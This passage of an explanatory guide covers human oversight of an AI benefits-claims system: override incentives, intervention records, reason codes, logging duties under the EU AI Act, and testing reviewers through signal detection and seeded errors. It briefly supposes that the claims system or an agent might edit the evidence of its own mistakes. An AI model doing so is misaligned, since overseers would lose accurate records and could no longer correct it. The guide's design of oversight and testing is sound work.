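If only overrides need a written reason, reviewers save time by agreeing with the system. Each of the office's eight reviewers makes almost four overrides a day. At ten minutes per reason, a reviewer who agrees with everything saves nearly 40 minutes a day. Reviewers are most likely to forgo an override when they are tired, behind schedule or unsure how to explain a sound doubt.

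Reviewers have reasons to agree with the system even when there is no form to fill in. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges bear for mistakes.

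More pressure doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

Making overrides harder should improve decisions on average if most overrides are mistakes, as in the bail study. Allegheny County's approval requirement didn't prevent all good overrides, since screeners still declined to investigate 43% of the families flagged by mistake. But nobody knows how many more they would have declined without it. Unless reviewers can tell which of their doubts are sound, a burden on every override deters good ones as much as bad ones.

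The office can keep the benefit of written reasons without penalising disagreement by asking reviewers for a one-minute note on every case. Writing 278 notes would take about 4.6 hours a day, slightly less than the 5 hours needed for 30 ten-minute explanations. Each note needs only the answer and the main evidence for it, and the format of the intervention record can make it quick to write.

### Judging the case first

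A stronger remedy is to have reviewers record a provisional answer, with the main evidence for it, before they see the system's recommendation. If the two agree, the review is over. If they differ, the reviewer reconsiders and explains the final decision, so switching to the system's answer takes as much explanation as keeping the original one.

If reviewers at the benefits office receive a batch containing only refusals, they know what the system recommended before they open a file. The office should mix the 150 refusals with the 90 low-confidence approvals and 38 sampled ones, and hide why each case was selected. A reviewer who always guessed "refusal" would then be right only 54% of the time.

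There is still little evidence for this method, and none of the field studies above tested it. Reviewers may also find it hard to give up a first answer. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They may often have agreed with the advice already, but reviewers who stick to a wrong first answer would override more good recommendations. Judging first also doesn't remove a reviewer's prejudices, which can shape the first answer.

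The method also takes more time, because reviewers can't start from the system's answer. If the average review, including the note, took 12 minutes instead of ten, the office would need ten reviewers instead of eight. The extra two minutes cost €2 per case. Using the simpler figure of €900 for any wrong decision, the office would recover that cost on refusals if the detection rate rose by a little over two percentage points and nothing else changed. But correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so each extra percentage point of false overrides cancels the benefit of nine points of improved detection. The office should try the method on old claims and measure both rates before adopting it.

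### Two claims

Suppose the income limit for a benefit is €1,400 a month. The system recommends refusing a claimant whose January payslip shows €1,650. The reviewer finds a letter from the employer, which arrived after the system processed the claim. It says the claimant's hours fell on 1 February and their monthly pay is now €1,100.

The reviewer should override the refusal because the letter contains a fact that the system did not have, the fact decides the claim, and another reviewer could check it in a minute. If the claimant had only mentioned the letter, the reviewer would need to ask for it before deciding. Either way, the reviewer should tell the team leader that the system missed a late document, because it may have missed others.

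In the second claim, the system recommends approval with low confidence. The claimant is a self-employed hairdresser who declares €600 a month. Nothing in the file contradicts this, but the reviewer thinks the covering letter sounds rehearsed and suspects undeclared cash work.

The reviewer should not override the approval just because the claimant's letter seems dishonest. That impression may be right, since experienced people notice things before they can explain them, but a second reviewer can't check it and might have found the same letter honest. The suspicion can be a reason to look for facts. If the file shows rent of €750, the reviewer can ask how the claimant pays it, and the answer may be savings or help from a relative. If it shows rent of €300 and no other conflict, the approval should stand.

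The reviewer could also ask for bank statements, but only if the office asks the same of every self-employed claimant with similar figures. Otherwise people whose letters make a bad impression would wait up to ten working days longer for their money than people with the same income who write better letters.

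## How to record interventions

An intervention record is an account of what a person reviewed, decided and did, and why. The log that an AI system's software keeps of its inputs, outputs and events is often not enough, because it may show only that someone pressed a button at a certain time. It doesn't show what that person had read or considered, or whether they could still have changed the result.

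### What the system log leaves out

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission web forum, describes a clinician who overrides a model's high-confidence recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can prove that the override happened, but it may not be able to establish what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether the clinician could still intervene at that moment. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that some of these facts exist only at the time of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct them unless software recorded them then.

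These are forum users' opinions and don't show how common the problem is, but it could arise at the benefits office. Even if the file contains an employer's letter that justifies an override, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the software displayed the letter or whether the reviewer read it.

Another forum user, Remy Wehrung, expects AI agents to collect this evidence because people can't document every decision when there are so many. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that an agent can check that a review took place, but can't supply the reviewer's reasons if the reviewer never gave any. The benefits office can divide the work in the same way, with ordinary software recording whatever it can observe and the reviewer adding only the decision and the reason for it.

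### The fields

A full record has eleven fields, and the reviewer fills in only two of them:

| Field | Who supplies it | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and system version | Software | Find every claim that a faulty version handled |
| Trigger | Software | Check whether each trigger finds errors |
| Time opened and time decided | Software | Spot reviews that were too short to be real |
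| Information shown | Software | Judge the reviewer on what was available then |
| AI output | Software | See what the system recommended, even after an update |
| Reviewer's decision | Reviewer | Compare the provisional and final answers with the system's |
| Reason code and short explanation | Reviewer | Group similar faults, and check a single decision against the file |
| Authority used | Software, from the reviewer's account | Check that the reviewer had the power to act and got any consent that the policy requires |
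| Whether the action was still reversible | Software | Tell whether the reviewer could prevent harm or only repair it |
| What followed | Software and the team leader | Check that the office carried out the decision |
| Later outcome | An auditor, months later | Learn whether the decision was right |

The software should lock each entry once the reviewer decides. Reviewers who spot a mistake can add a dated correction but can't rewrite the original, because people can easily change their reasons once they know how a case turned out.

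The reversibility field matters most for AI agents, because their actions may take effect before a reviewer objects. If the log showed only "objection accepted", an objection that came too late would look successful.

The record of a suspension also needs details such as what the reviewer stopped, how many claims were waiting, whom the office informed and what evidence justified the restart.

### One claim, two records

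As an example, the table shows a full record and a poor record of the review in which the reviewer overrode the refusal because of an employer's letter.

| Field | Full record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Case and system version | Claim 20417; version 4.2 | Claim 20417 |
| Trigger | Recommendation to refuse | Blank |
| Time opened and time decided | 16 February, 10.03 and 10.14 | 16 February, 10.14 |
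| Information shown | Application; January payslip; employer's letter, scanned at 8.40 that day | "Full file" |
| AI output | Refuse, because income of €1,650 exceeds the limit; produced at 2.10 | Refuse |
| Reviewer's decision | Provisional answer: approve. Final answer: approve | Approve |
| Reason | Code 1, missing or misread evidence. "Employer's letter gives pay of €1,100 from 1 February. System ran before it arrived." | "Other. Override appropriate." |
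| Authority used | Reviewer's own; changing a refusal to an approval needs no second reviewer | Reviewer's initials |
| Still reversible? | Yes; the refusal letter was due to go out at 5 p.m. | Blank |
| What followed | Approval sent at 5 p.m.; team leader told at 10.20 that the system had missed a late document | Blank |
| Later outcome | 18 May: payslips for February to April show €1,100 a month | Blank |

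Both reviewers made the same correct decision, but an auditor reading the poor record could not tell whether the reviewer had found a new fact or simply felt sorry for the claimant. The auditor could find the letter in the file but would have to guess whether the reviewer relied on it. The record also doesn't show whether the review took eleven minutes or two seconds.

The cause missing from the poor record could affect other claimants. The full record shows that the system ran at 2.10 and missed a letter scanned at 8.40, so the office can look for other claims with documents that arrived in between. Without these details, the office corrects one claim but may keep refusing others for the same reason.

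### Agreement and inaction

Reviewers at the benefits office override about 30 recommendations a day and agree with the other 248 they review. About nine of those 248 are wrong. If the office recorded only overrides, it would have no information about the errors its reviewers missed.

Suppose the reviewer of claim 20417 had overlooked the letter and agreed with the refusal. If the claimant appealed, a full record would show that the software had displayed the letter and that the reviewer's explanation cited only the January payslip. The office could then ask why the reviewer had missed the letter. Perhaps the software listed new documents at the bottom of the screen.

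Records of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI can also matter in court, because records of overrides don't show how staff reviewed the decisions they accepted. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show that its staff had done much more than go along with the software when they deactivated drivers' accounts.

People who oversee the whole system should also record decisions not to intervene. A team leader who reads the weekly error report and decides not to restrict the system should record the warning, the reason for the decision and a date to review it. Otherwise, if complaints double the next month, the office can't tell whether the team leader judged the warning harmless or never read it. Records of agent approvals need similar entries for requests that the approver rejected or left unanswered.

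### Compulsory reasons in hospitals

Hospitals have years of experience with override records. Their prescribing software warns physicians about problems such as allergies and drug interactions. Physicians can override a warning and prescribe anyway, but they often have to give a reason.

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The studies' assessors generally checked the physicians' reasons against guidelines and patients' charts. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study, and for drug interactions the range was 0% to 95%. An override can be wrong even when the physician's stated reason is true, so these figures are only a rough guide to how accurate the reasons were. Assessors who rated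 the same overrides mostly agreed, which suggests that a trained person with the patient's chart can usually tell a good override from a bad one.

The reasons alone are often much less useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them, and the software required them to choose a reason from a menu each time. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for 43.4%. The second option only restates that the physician overrode the alert, so about 81% of these compulsory entries contained no reason.

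Physicians could also type an explanation. They did so in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "Gjgfh" or a single letter.

Two pharmacists checked 307 of the 4.2 million overrides against patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate, but only 43.2% when the alert concerned a newly recorded drug allergy. They sampled similar numbers from most types of alert, so the overall figure doesn't hold for all the overrides. The hospitals had a serious problem with allergy alerts, and their recorded reasons for overrides could hardly have revealed it.

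The study by Alsaidan and colleagues shows that making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee useful answers. It can't show that compulsion caused the bad data, because it did not compare compulsory reasons with optional ones. The number of alerts probably contributed, since physicians treating inpatients received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered. The menu was also poor, because several options were for recording who approved the override, not the reason for it.

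People can use an "other" option to avoid giving a reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, prescribers chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and explained only 18 of those 98. Assessors judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. The most common reason, given for 43.9% of overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". Nobody can check until later whether that monitoring happened, so a record needs a field for what followed.

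### Reason codes for the benefits office

A good reason code names a type of fact that someone else can check. The office can use its four permitted grounds for an override as the first four codes. It also needs codes for cases in which the reviewer does not override:

- Code 5: the evidence supports the recommendation. The reviewer names the document that decides the claim.
- Code 6: the recommendation stands, but the reviewer has a doubt about how the system reached it. The reviewer describes the doubt.
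- Code 7: the reviewer can't decide yet. The reviewer notes what information is missing and whom they have asked for it.

Code 6 is for reporting possible faults that don't justify an override, not suspicions about claimants. A reviewer who thinks the hairdresser's letter sounds rehearsed should leave that out, because the next person to open the file might treat a hunch as evidence.

The menu should have no default answer and no "other" option. A reviewer with an unusual case can use code 4, "another relevant fact", but has to name the fact. The software should also ask for a link to the document that supports the explanation. Reviewers can still paste in a stock phrase, but an auditor checking a sample can easily catch a link to the wrong payslip.

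### What banks must document

European banks have had to document overrides for over a decade. With a regulator's permission, a bank can use its own models to grade borrowers by how likely they are to default, and the grades help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Moving a borrower to a better grade usually lowers that requirement, so regulators have good reason to ask who did it and why.

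Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes in an answer to a question about rating models, sets out the duties. The 2024 revision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changed only the first paragraph of Article 172, so these duties still stand. The EBA's guidelines add further checks, which Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* reproduces. Most of them have an equivalent at the benefits office:

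| What a bank must or should do | Equivalent at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Document when judgement may override a rating | The list of permitted grounds |
| Document who approves overrides | The authority table |
| Record each override and who was responsible | The intervention record |
| Analyse how overridden loans perform, including by the person responsible | Follow up overridden claims, including by reviewer |
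| Improve the model if there are many overrides | Have the supplier fix faults that reviewers keep reporting |
| Compare the model's performance before and after overrides | Compare the accuracy of the recommendations with that of the final decisions |

The fourth row is the most valuable because it requires banks to find out whether their overrides were good decisions. Many organisations stop at the third row, and nobody reads the records they keep.

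The guidelines also separate overrides of a model's inputs from overrides of its outputs, according to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017). The benefits office needs the same distinction. Suppose the reviewer of claim 20417 had entered the new income of €1,100 and run the system again. The system would have recommended approval, the reviewer would have agreed, and a count of output overrides would have missed the correction. The office should therefore record any change to the system's inputs as an intervention.

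*Rating Override*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), is another useful template for reason codes. Its examples of reasons for an override include an event specific to one borrower, an event affecting a whole industry or region, and a change in something that the model leaves out. Each points to information that the model may lack. The guidance also calls for limits on how often bankers may override a rating, but these would suit the benefits office as poorly as any other cap on overrides.

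Not all financial rules require this much. Under the UK rule in Better Regulation's *Article 7 Overrides*, managers of money market funds may override their own credit assessments only in exceptional circumstances, and must record who was responsible and the objective reason. From that record, an auditor would know whom to question but not what the manager had looked at.

The bank model has two gaps. Article 172(3) covers overrides but not agreements, so a bank could comply without recording how its staff reviewed the ratings they left unchanged. Banks also learn fairly reliably whether a borrower has defaulted, but a benefits office may never hear from someone it wrongly refused. The office therefore has to check outcomes itself, for instance by having an auditor recheck a sample of refusals after three months.

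### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but contains little about the people who review their outputs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments delayed the logging rules but did not change their content.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields to record. One European standard for high-risk AI, covering quality management, came out in October 2026, but the European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development, so providers have little detailed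 guidance on what to log.

Remote biometric identification is the exception. For these systems, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item is the closest thing in Article 12 to an intervention record. An investigator can use it to identify the two people who confirmed a match, but not to learn what they compared or why they were convinced. When a system identifies people from earlier footage or images, Article 26 also requires the deployer to document each use in the relevant police file.

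Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many decisions about people. The physician who challenged Cigna over a $350 blood test won seven months after the test. A company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. The benefits office should keep records until the last date on which it might need them. If claimants have 12 months to appeal and an appeal can take another eight, it should keep logs and intervention records for 20 months, and longer if a dispute is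 still open.

A retention policy helps only if it covers the right system. Mid-sized companies often can't prove that their policies cover particular AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The office can check for both problems twice a year by picking a claim from five months ago and asking a technician to produce its log by the end of the day.

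### What to get from the provider by contract

Both retention duties apply only to logs that the organisation controls. If the benefits office uses a system that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold all the logs, and the office may have no copy when a claimant appeals. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. Article 21 lets competent authorities request the provider's logs but gives deployers no such right, so the office has to secure access by contract.

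DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests questions to settle before signing, including which logs the buyer will get, whether it can reconstruct the path to a decision, and whether the system captures overrides together with their reasons. For the benefits office, the contract should provide for:

- a copy of every log entry about the office's claims, in a format that its own software can read;
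- a version number on every recommendation, and notice before each update;
- a record of the documents and data that the system used for each claim;
- storage for the office's full 20 months, with no deletion during a dispute;
- a complete export when the contract ends, including if the provider goes out of business.

Exporting the provider's records to the office's own servers every day is safer than relying on a right to request them, because the provider may be slow to answer or may have a stake in a dispute. The office should keep the intervention records on its own servers from the start, since the provider doesn't need reviewers' names to improve its product. Neither the claims system nor the office's agent should be able to edit the evidence of its own mistakes.

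Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general AI system, such as a chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including keeping logs. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by supplying technical documentation, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A benefits office that used a general chatbot to decide claims could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The office should read the chatbot's terms of use before any caseworker uses it to decide claims.

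### Time, surveillance, personal data and blame

The most common complaint about records will probably be that they take too long. A five-minute form for each of the 278 reviews would take about 23 hours a day, nearly half of the eight reviewers' combined time, leaving them less time to read the files. The office should keep the reviewer's part to about a minute, with one code, one link and a sentence or two. It should time the process with real cases before launch and, once a year, drop any field that nobody has used.

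Reviewers may also object that the record is a way to watch them. They are partly right, since it shows who decided each case and how long they took. Managers could use the times to rank reviewers by speed, as Cigna did with its doctors' scorecards, and reviewers would respond by rushing. If managers instead treated long times as a sign of thoroughness, some reviewers would leave files open without reading them. The times are good evidence only when they are too short for a real review, such as two seconds for a claim, because a file can stay open for ten minutes unread.

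Before launch, the office should tell reviewers what it records and agree with their representatives on how the records will be used. It shouldn't record keystrokes or film screens, because neither would show what a reviewer was thinking. Team leaders can work from group figures, while a small audit team has access to individual ones. An AI system that rates reviewers from these records could itself be high-risk. If it is, the European Commission's text of Article 26 would require the office to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

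Records should also protect claimants' privacy. A benefits file may contain medical reports and bank statements, and copying them into every record would create a second store of sensitive data. The record should instead link to the exact version of each document that the reviewer saw, and the office should keep those versions for as long as it keeps the record. The EDPS checklist recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need, and written explanations should follow the same principle. "Medical report of 3 March supports the claim" is enough for an auditor, who can open the report if necessary. Reviewers should write every explanation knowing that the claimant may ask to read it. The software should delete records automatically when their retention period ends.

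Blame is the hardest of these problems. A detailed record makes it easy to identify the person who approved a bad decision, but much harder to see the part played by the manager who set the workload or the supplier who changed the model. Reviewers who expect managers to use their notes against them will write as little as possible. Some will avoid overrides and others will choose whichever code seems safest, which would leave the office with the same kind of data as the hospitals in Riyadh.

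Requiring a note on every case reduces this risk, because reviewers who disagree are then not the only ones who write one. The office should also judge each decision on the information shown to the reviewer at the time. A full record protects the reviewer by showing what that information was. If the employer's letter in claim 20417 had arrived at noon, the record would prove that a reviewer who agreed with the refusal at 10.14 could not have seen it.

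After a serious error, investigators should examine the reviewer's caseload that day, the screen layout and the system version before looking at the reviewer's conduct. A pattern of missed errors should lead first to training or a lighter workload. The policy should allow discipline for falsifying a record or deliberately mistreating claimants, but not for an honest mistake that the reviewer recorded. Managers will sometimes be tempted to punish such mistakes anyway, especially when a case reaches the newspapers, so someone outside the claims service should have to approve any disciplinary use of the records.

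## How to test whether oversight works

According to the benefits office's intervention records, reviewers replace the recommendation in about 30 of the 278 cases they review each day, an override rate of 10.8%. The office can't tell from that rate whether its reviewers are any good, because accepting a wrong recommendation counts the same as accepting a correct one.

### Why an override rate proves little

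On an average day, 28.6 of the 278 reviewed recommendations are wrong and 249.4 are right. Three very different teams could review them and end up with almost the same override rate:

| Reviewers | Override rate | Errors corrected | Good recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left in the day's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 10.3% | 28.6 | 0 | 11 |
| The office's reviewers | 10.8% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
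| Reviewers who override at random | 10.8% | 3 | 27 | 64 |

Without any review, the office would make 40 wrong decisions a day. Its reviewers bring that down to 30, while reviewers who overrode at random would raise it to 64. (These figures describe reviewers' own decisions, before a second person confirms any change from approval to refusal.)

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose overrides fall to about 14 a day. The supplier may have improved the system so much that only five of the 278 recommendations are wrong. Or the reviewers may be rushing, so that they correct 35% of errors instead of 70% and override fewer correct recommendations. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell whether the system had improved or the reviewers needed a smaller caseload.

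### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they analyse it with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the system's output, and each review has one of four results:

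| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | Hit: 20 a day | Miss: 8.6 a day |
| Recommendation is right | False alarm: 10 a day | Correct rejection: 239.4 a day |

"Correct rejection" means that the reviewer rightly rejects the idea that something is wrong. The detection rate is 20 out of 28.6 (top row), or 70%. The false-override rate is 10 out of 249.4 (bottom row), or 4%. Although this rate is low, a third of all overrides are mistakes, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by almost nine to one.

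Both rates depend on two things. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The *threshold* is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before overriding. Langer and colleagues call a person's tendency to report errors, given the same evidence, response bias. The standard formulas are:

Sensitivity = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

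Threshold = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-override rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the office's reviewers, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(4%) is −1.75. Their sensitivity is therefore 2.27, compared with zero for a reviewer who guessed. Their threshold is 0.61, and a positive threshold means that they lean towards leaving recommendations alone.

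If reviewers changed their threshold but got no better at telling right from wrong, the theory predicts these results:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-override rate | Overrides a day | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 48% | 1% | 16 | 29 |
| Current | 70% | 4% | 30 | 30 |
| Lower | 84% | 10% | 49 | 41 |

Reviewers with the lower threshold catch the most errors, but they also overturn so many correct recommendations that the office would do about as well with no review. The higher threshold leaves the fewest wrong decisions, but about eight of the day's 15 wrong refusals would go out, compared with four or five now. The office might reasonably accept one more wrong decision a day to send out fewer wrong refusals.

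The distinction also helps the office choose a remedy. Clearer grounds for an override can move the threshold. Raising sensitivity requires reviewers to have better information, more time or more skill.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why measuring overall accuracy isn't enough to test oversight. In its experiment, 290 people in the UK judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Another group had a tool for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. They needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per set of words, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

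Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not affect their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but this is weak evidence about professionals because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. They also measured the threshold for accepting a theme, not for overriding an AI system. Still, the same thing could happen at the benefits office, where new software might turn wrong approvals into wrong refusals without changing the total number of mistakes. The office should therefore compare each kind of error before and after a change.

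Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. For example, a reviewer might object that the system asks self-employed claimants for more documents than it asks employees for. The office must decide whether that difference is unfair before it can count the objection as a hit or a false alarm.

### How to find the errors that reviewers miss

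False alarms are fairly easy to find because they are all among the day's 30 overrides. Auditors could recheck a sample of 100 overrides to learn roughly what share were mistakes. Misses are harder to find because only 8.6 of the day's 248 agreements are wrong, so auditors would have to recheck about 29 agreements to find one.

The office could ask a second person to decide a random sample of reviewed claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The second person's mistakes can badly distort the result, however. Suppose this person has the same 70% and 4% rates as the first reviewer and makes mistakes independently. Out of 278 recommendations, the second person would call about 30 wrong, and the first reviewer would have overridden only 14 of those. If the office treated the second person's answers as correct, it would estimate the detection rate at 48% rather than 70%.

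A panel could settle the cases where the two people disagree. Even if the panel never made a mistake, the estimate would be about 77%, which is slightly too high because nobody would recheck the errors that both people missed. Confusing files would push the estimate even higher.

Appeals reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed, but mostly claims that were wrongly refused. The office should also record whether the evidence that won an appeal was already in the file, because a reviewer can't have missed evidence that the claimant supplied afterwards.

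Later outcomes can settle some factual questions. For example, three months of payslips can confirm what a claimant was earning. But outcomes are much less useful for judging whether someone's hardship was serious enough to qualify, and they arrive too late for the office to notice that reviewers are tired this week.

### Seeded errors

The office can measure the detection rate more directly by adding test claims to reviewers' queues with recommendations that it knows are wrong. These are *seeded errors*. The number it needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

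*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

Here *p* is the expected detection rate, *m* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. If *p* is 0.70 and *m* is 0.10, *n* is 80.7, so the office needs about 81 seeded errors to estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points.

Without seeding, auditors would have to recheck about 787 reviewed cases to find 81 errors, which would take 131 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing 81 seeded errors takes 13.5 hours, plus the time to write them. The eight reviewers can handle 288 cases a day and normally receive 278, so the office could seed eight errors a day and finish in just over ten working days without delaying any real claims.

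It could use the other two places for correct recommendations that look suspicious, such as an approval for someone whose income doubled for one month because of a bonus. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, explains that a test that counts only the errors reviewers catch rewards suspicion. If every strange claim in the queue were a trap, reviewers could score well by overriding anything strange.

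The office should seed both wrong refusals and wrong approvals and report them separately, because people may not catch both equally well. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was either 8 or 2, and the teachers had a list showing which answers were right. Some were told that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI system. When the suggestion was too low, teachers who thought it came from AI gave marks an estimated 22% further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When the suggestion was too high, its stated source made no significant difference.

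Each teacher marked only one invented exercise, and no student was affected, so teachers might behave differently at work. Still, a harsh mark resembles a wrong refusal, so an office that planted only wrong approvals in its tests could miss reviewers deferring to wrong refusals.

### What airports have learned from seeding

Airport security has used seeded errors for many years. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, so many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener suspects a threat, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

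The best evidence on how well this works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They studied nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projected images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

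Screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the projected images. The airport could therefore use scores on the projected images to compare screeners or follow trends, but not to estimate how many real weapons they would catch. The benefits office should be similarly cautious with its seeded results. The airport data also had no usable false-alarm rate, so Buser and colleagues could not separate how well screeners distinguished threats from harmless items from how readily they flagged something as a threat.

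Their results also show how much data is needed to judge an individual. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and that took 214 images on average. A standard formula predicted the effect of changing the number of images well:

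*r*₂ = *kr*₁/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

Here *r*₁ is the original reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many images. If the office's seeded errors worked like the airport's images, 20 per reviewer would give a reliability of 0.32, meaning about two-thirds of the differences between reviewers' scores would be due to chance. At one seeded error per reviewer per day, the office would need about five months to reach 0.7. After two weeks, it can judge the team but shouldn't rank individual reviewers.

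Seeding can also change the performance it measures, because people are more likely to miss errors that rarely occur. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory task in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials with a known target and feedback, with hardly any more false alarms. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the extra trials contained the matching kind. A benefits office that seeded only misread payslips might therefore improve its reviewers' detection of misread payslips without much improving their detection of other errors.

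### Realism and ethics

If reviewers can recognise a seeded error by its appearance, the test measures only how well they spot fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with added threats. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags.

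The benefits office can avoid much of this by basing its seeded claims on real errors, with new names and figures. Their payslips should match genuine ones in layout and scan quality. A few reviewers could then try to pick out the seeded claims from a mixed pile, and the office should rewrite any they identify easily.

The EDPS's 2026 checklist recommends regularly injecting anomalies as "red team" tests and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS adds that the tests must not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The office's software must therefore remove any claim planted as a test before anyone sends a letter or payment, and the claim must be fictitious so that a real person's benefit never depends on a test.

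Reviewers should know that the office seeds errors, but not which claims contain them, and should get the right answer soon after each one. Testing people secretly would damage the trust they need to report their own mistakes. The office also has to prepare for a reviewer who sees several seeded errors and suspends the system, which would delay hundreds of real claims. Someone on duty should have the list of seeded claims and be able to tell the director at once that the errors were seeded. The reviewer should also hear that suspending the system was the right thing to do.

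### When a result should lead to action

Seeded tests take weeks, but the office can monitor overrides every day. Some variation is normal even if nothing has changed. If each of 278 reviews has a 10.8% chance of ending in an override, the standard deviation of the daily total is:

√(278 × 0.108 × 0.892) = about 5.2

Three standard deviations either side of 30 gives *control limits* of about 14.5 and 45.5. A day with 14 or fewer overrides, or 46 or more, should start an inquiry. Chance alone would produce such a day less than once a year. The calculation assumes that cases are independent and that their mix stays the same, so the office should check the limits against its own past data. It should exclude seeded claims from the count and recalculate the limits for days with fewer reviews.

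Daily limits can easily miss a gradual decline. If the detection rate fell from 70% to 50%, overrides would drop only to about 24 a day, well within the limits. A monthly check would catch the decline, because the office would expect 600 overrides over 20 working days, with limits of about 531 and 669, and would see only about 486. Neither check would detect reviewers who override at random, because they produce the same 30 overrides a day, so the office still needs seeded tests.

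The policy should specify who receives each result and what that person must do:

| Result | Who receives it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
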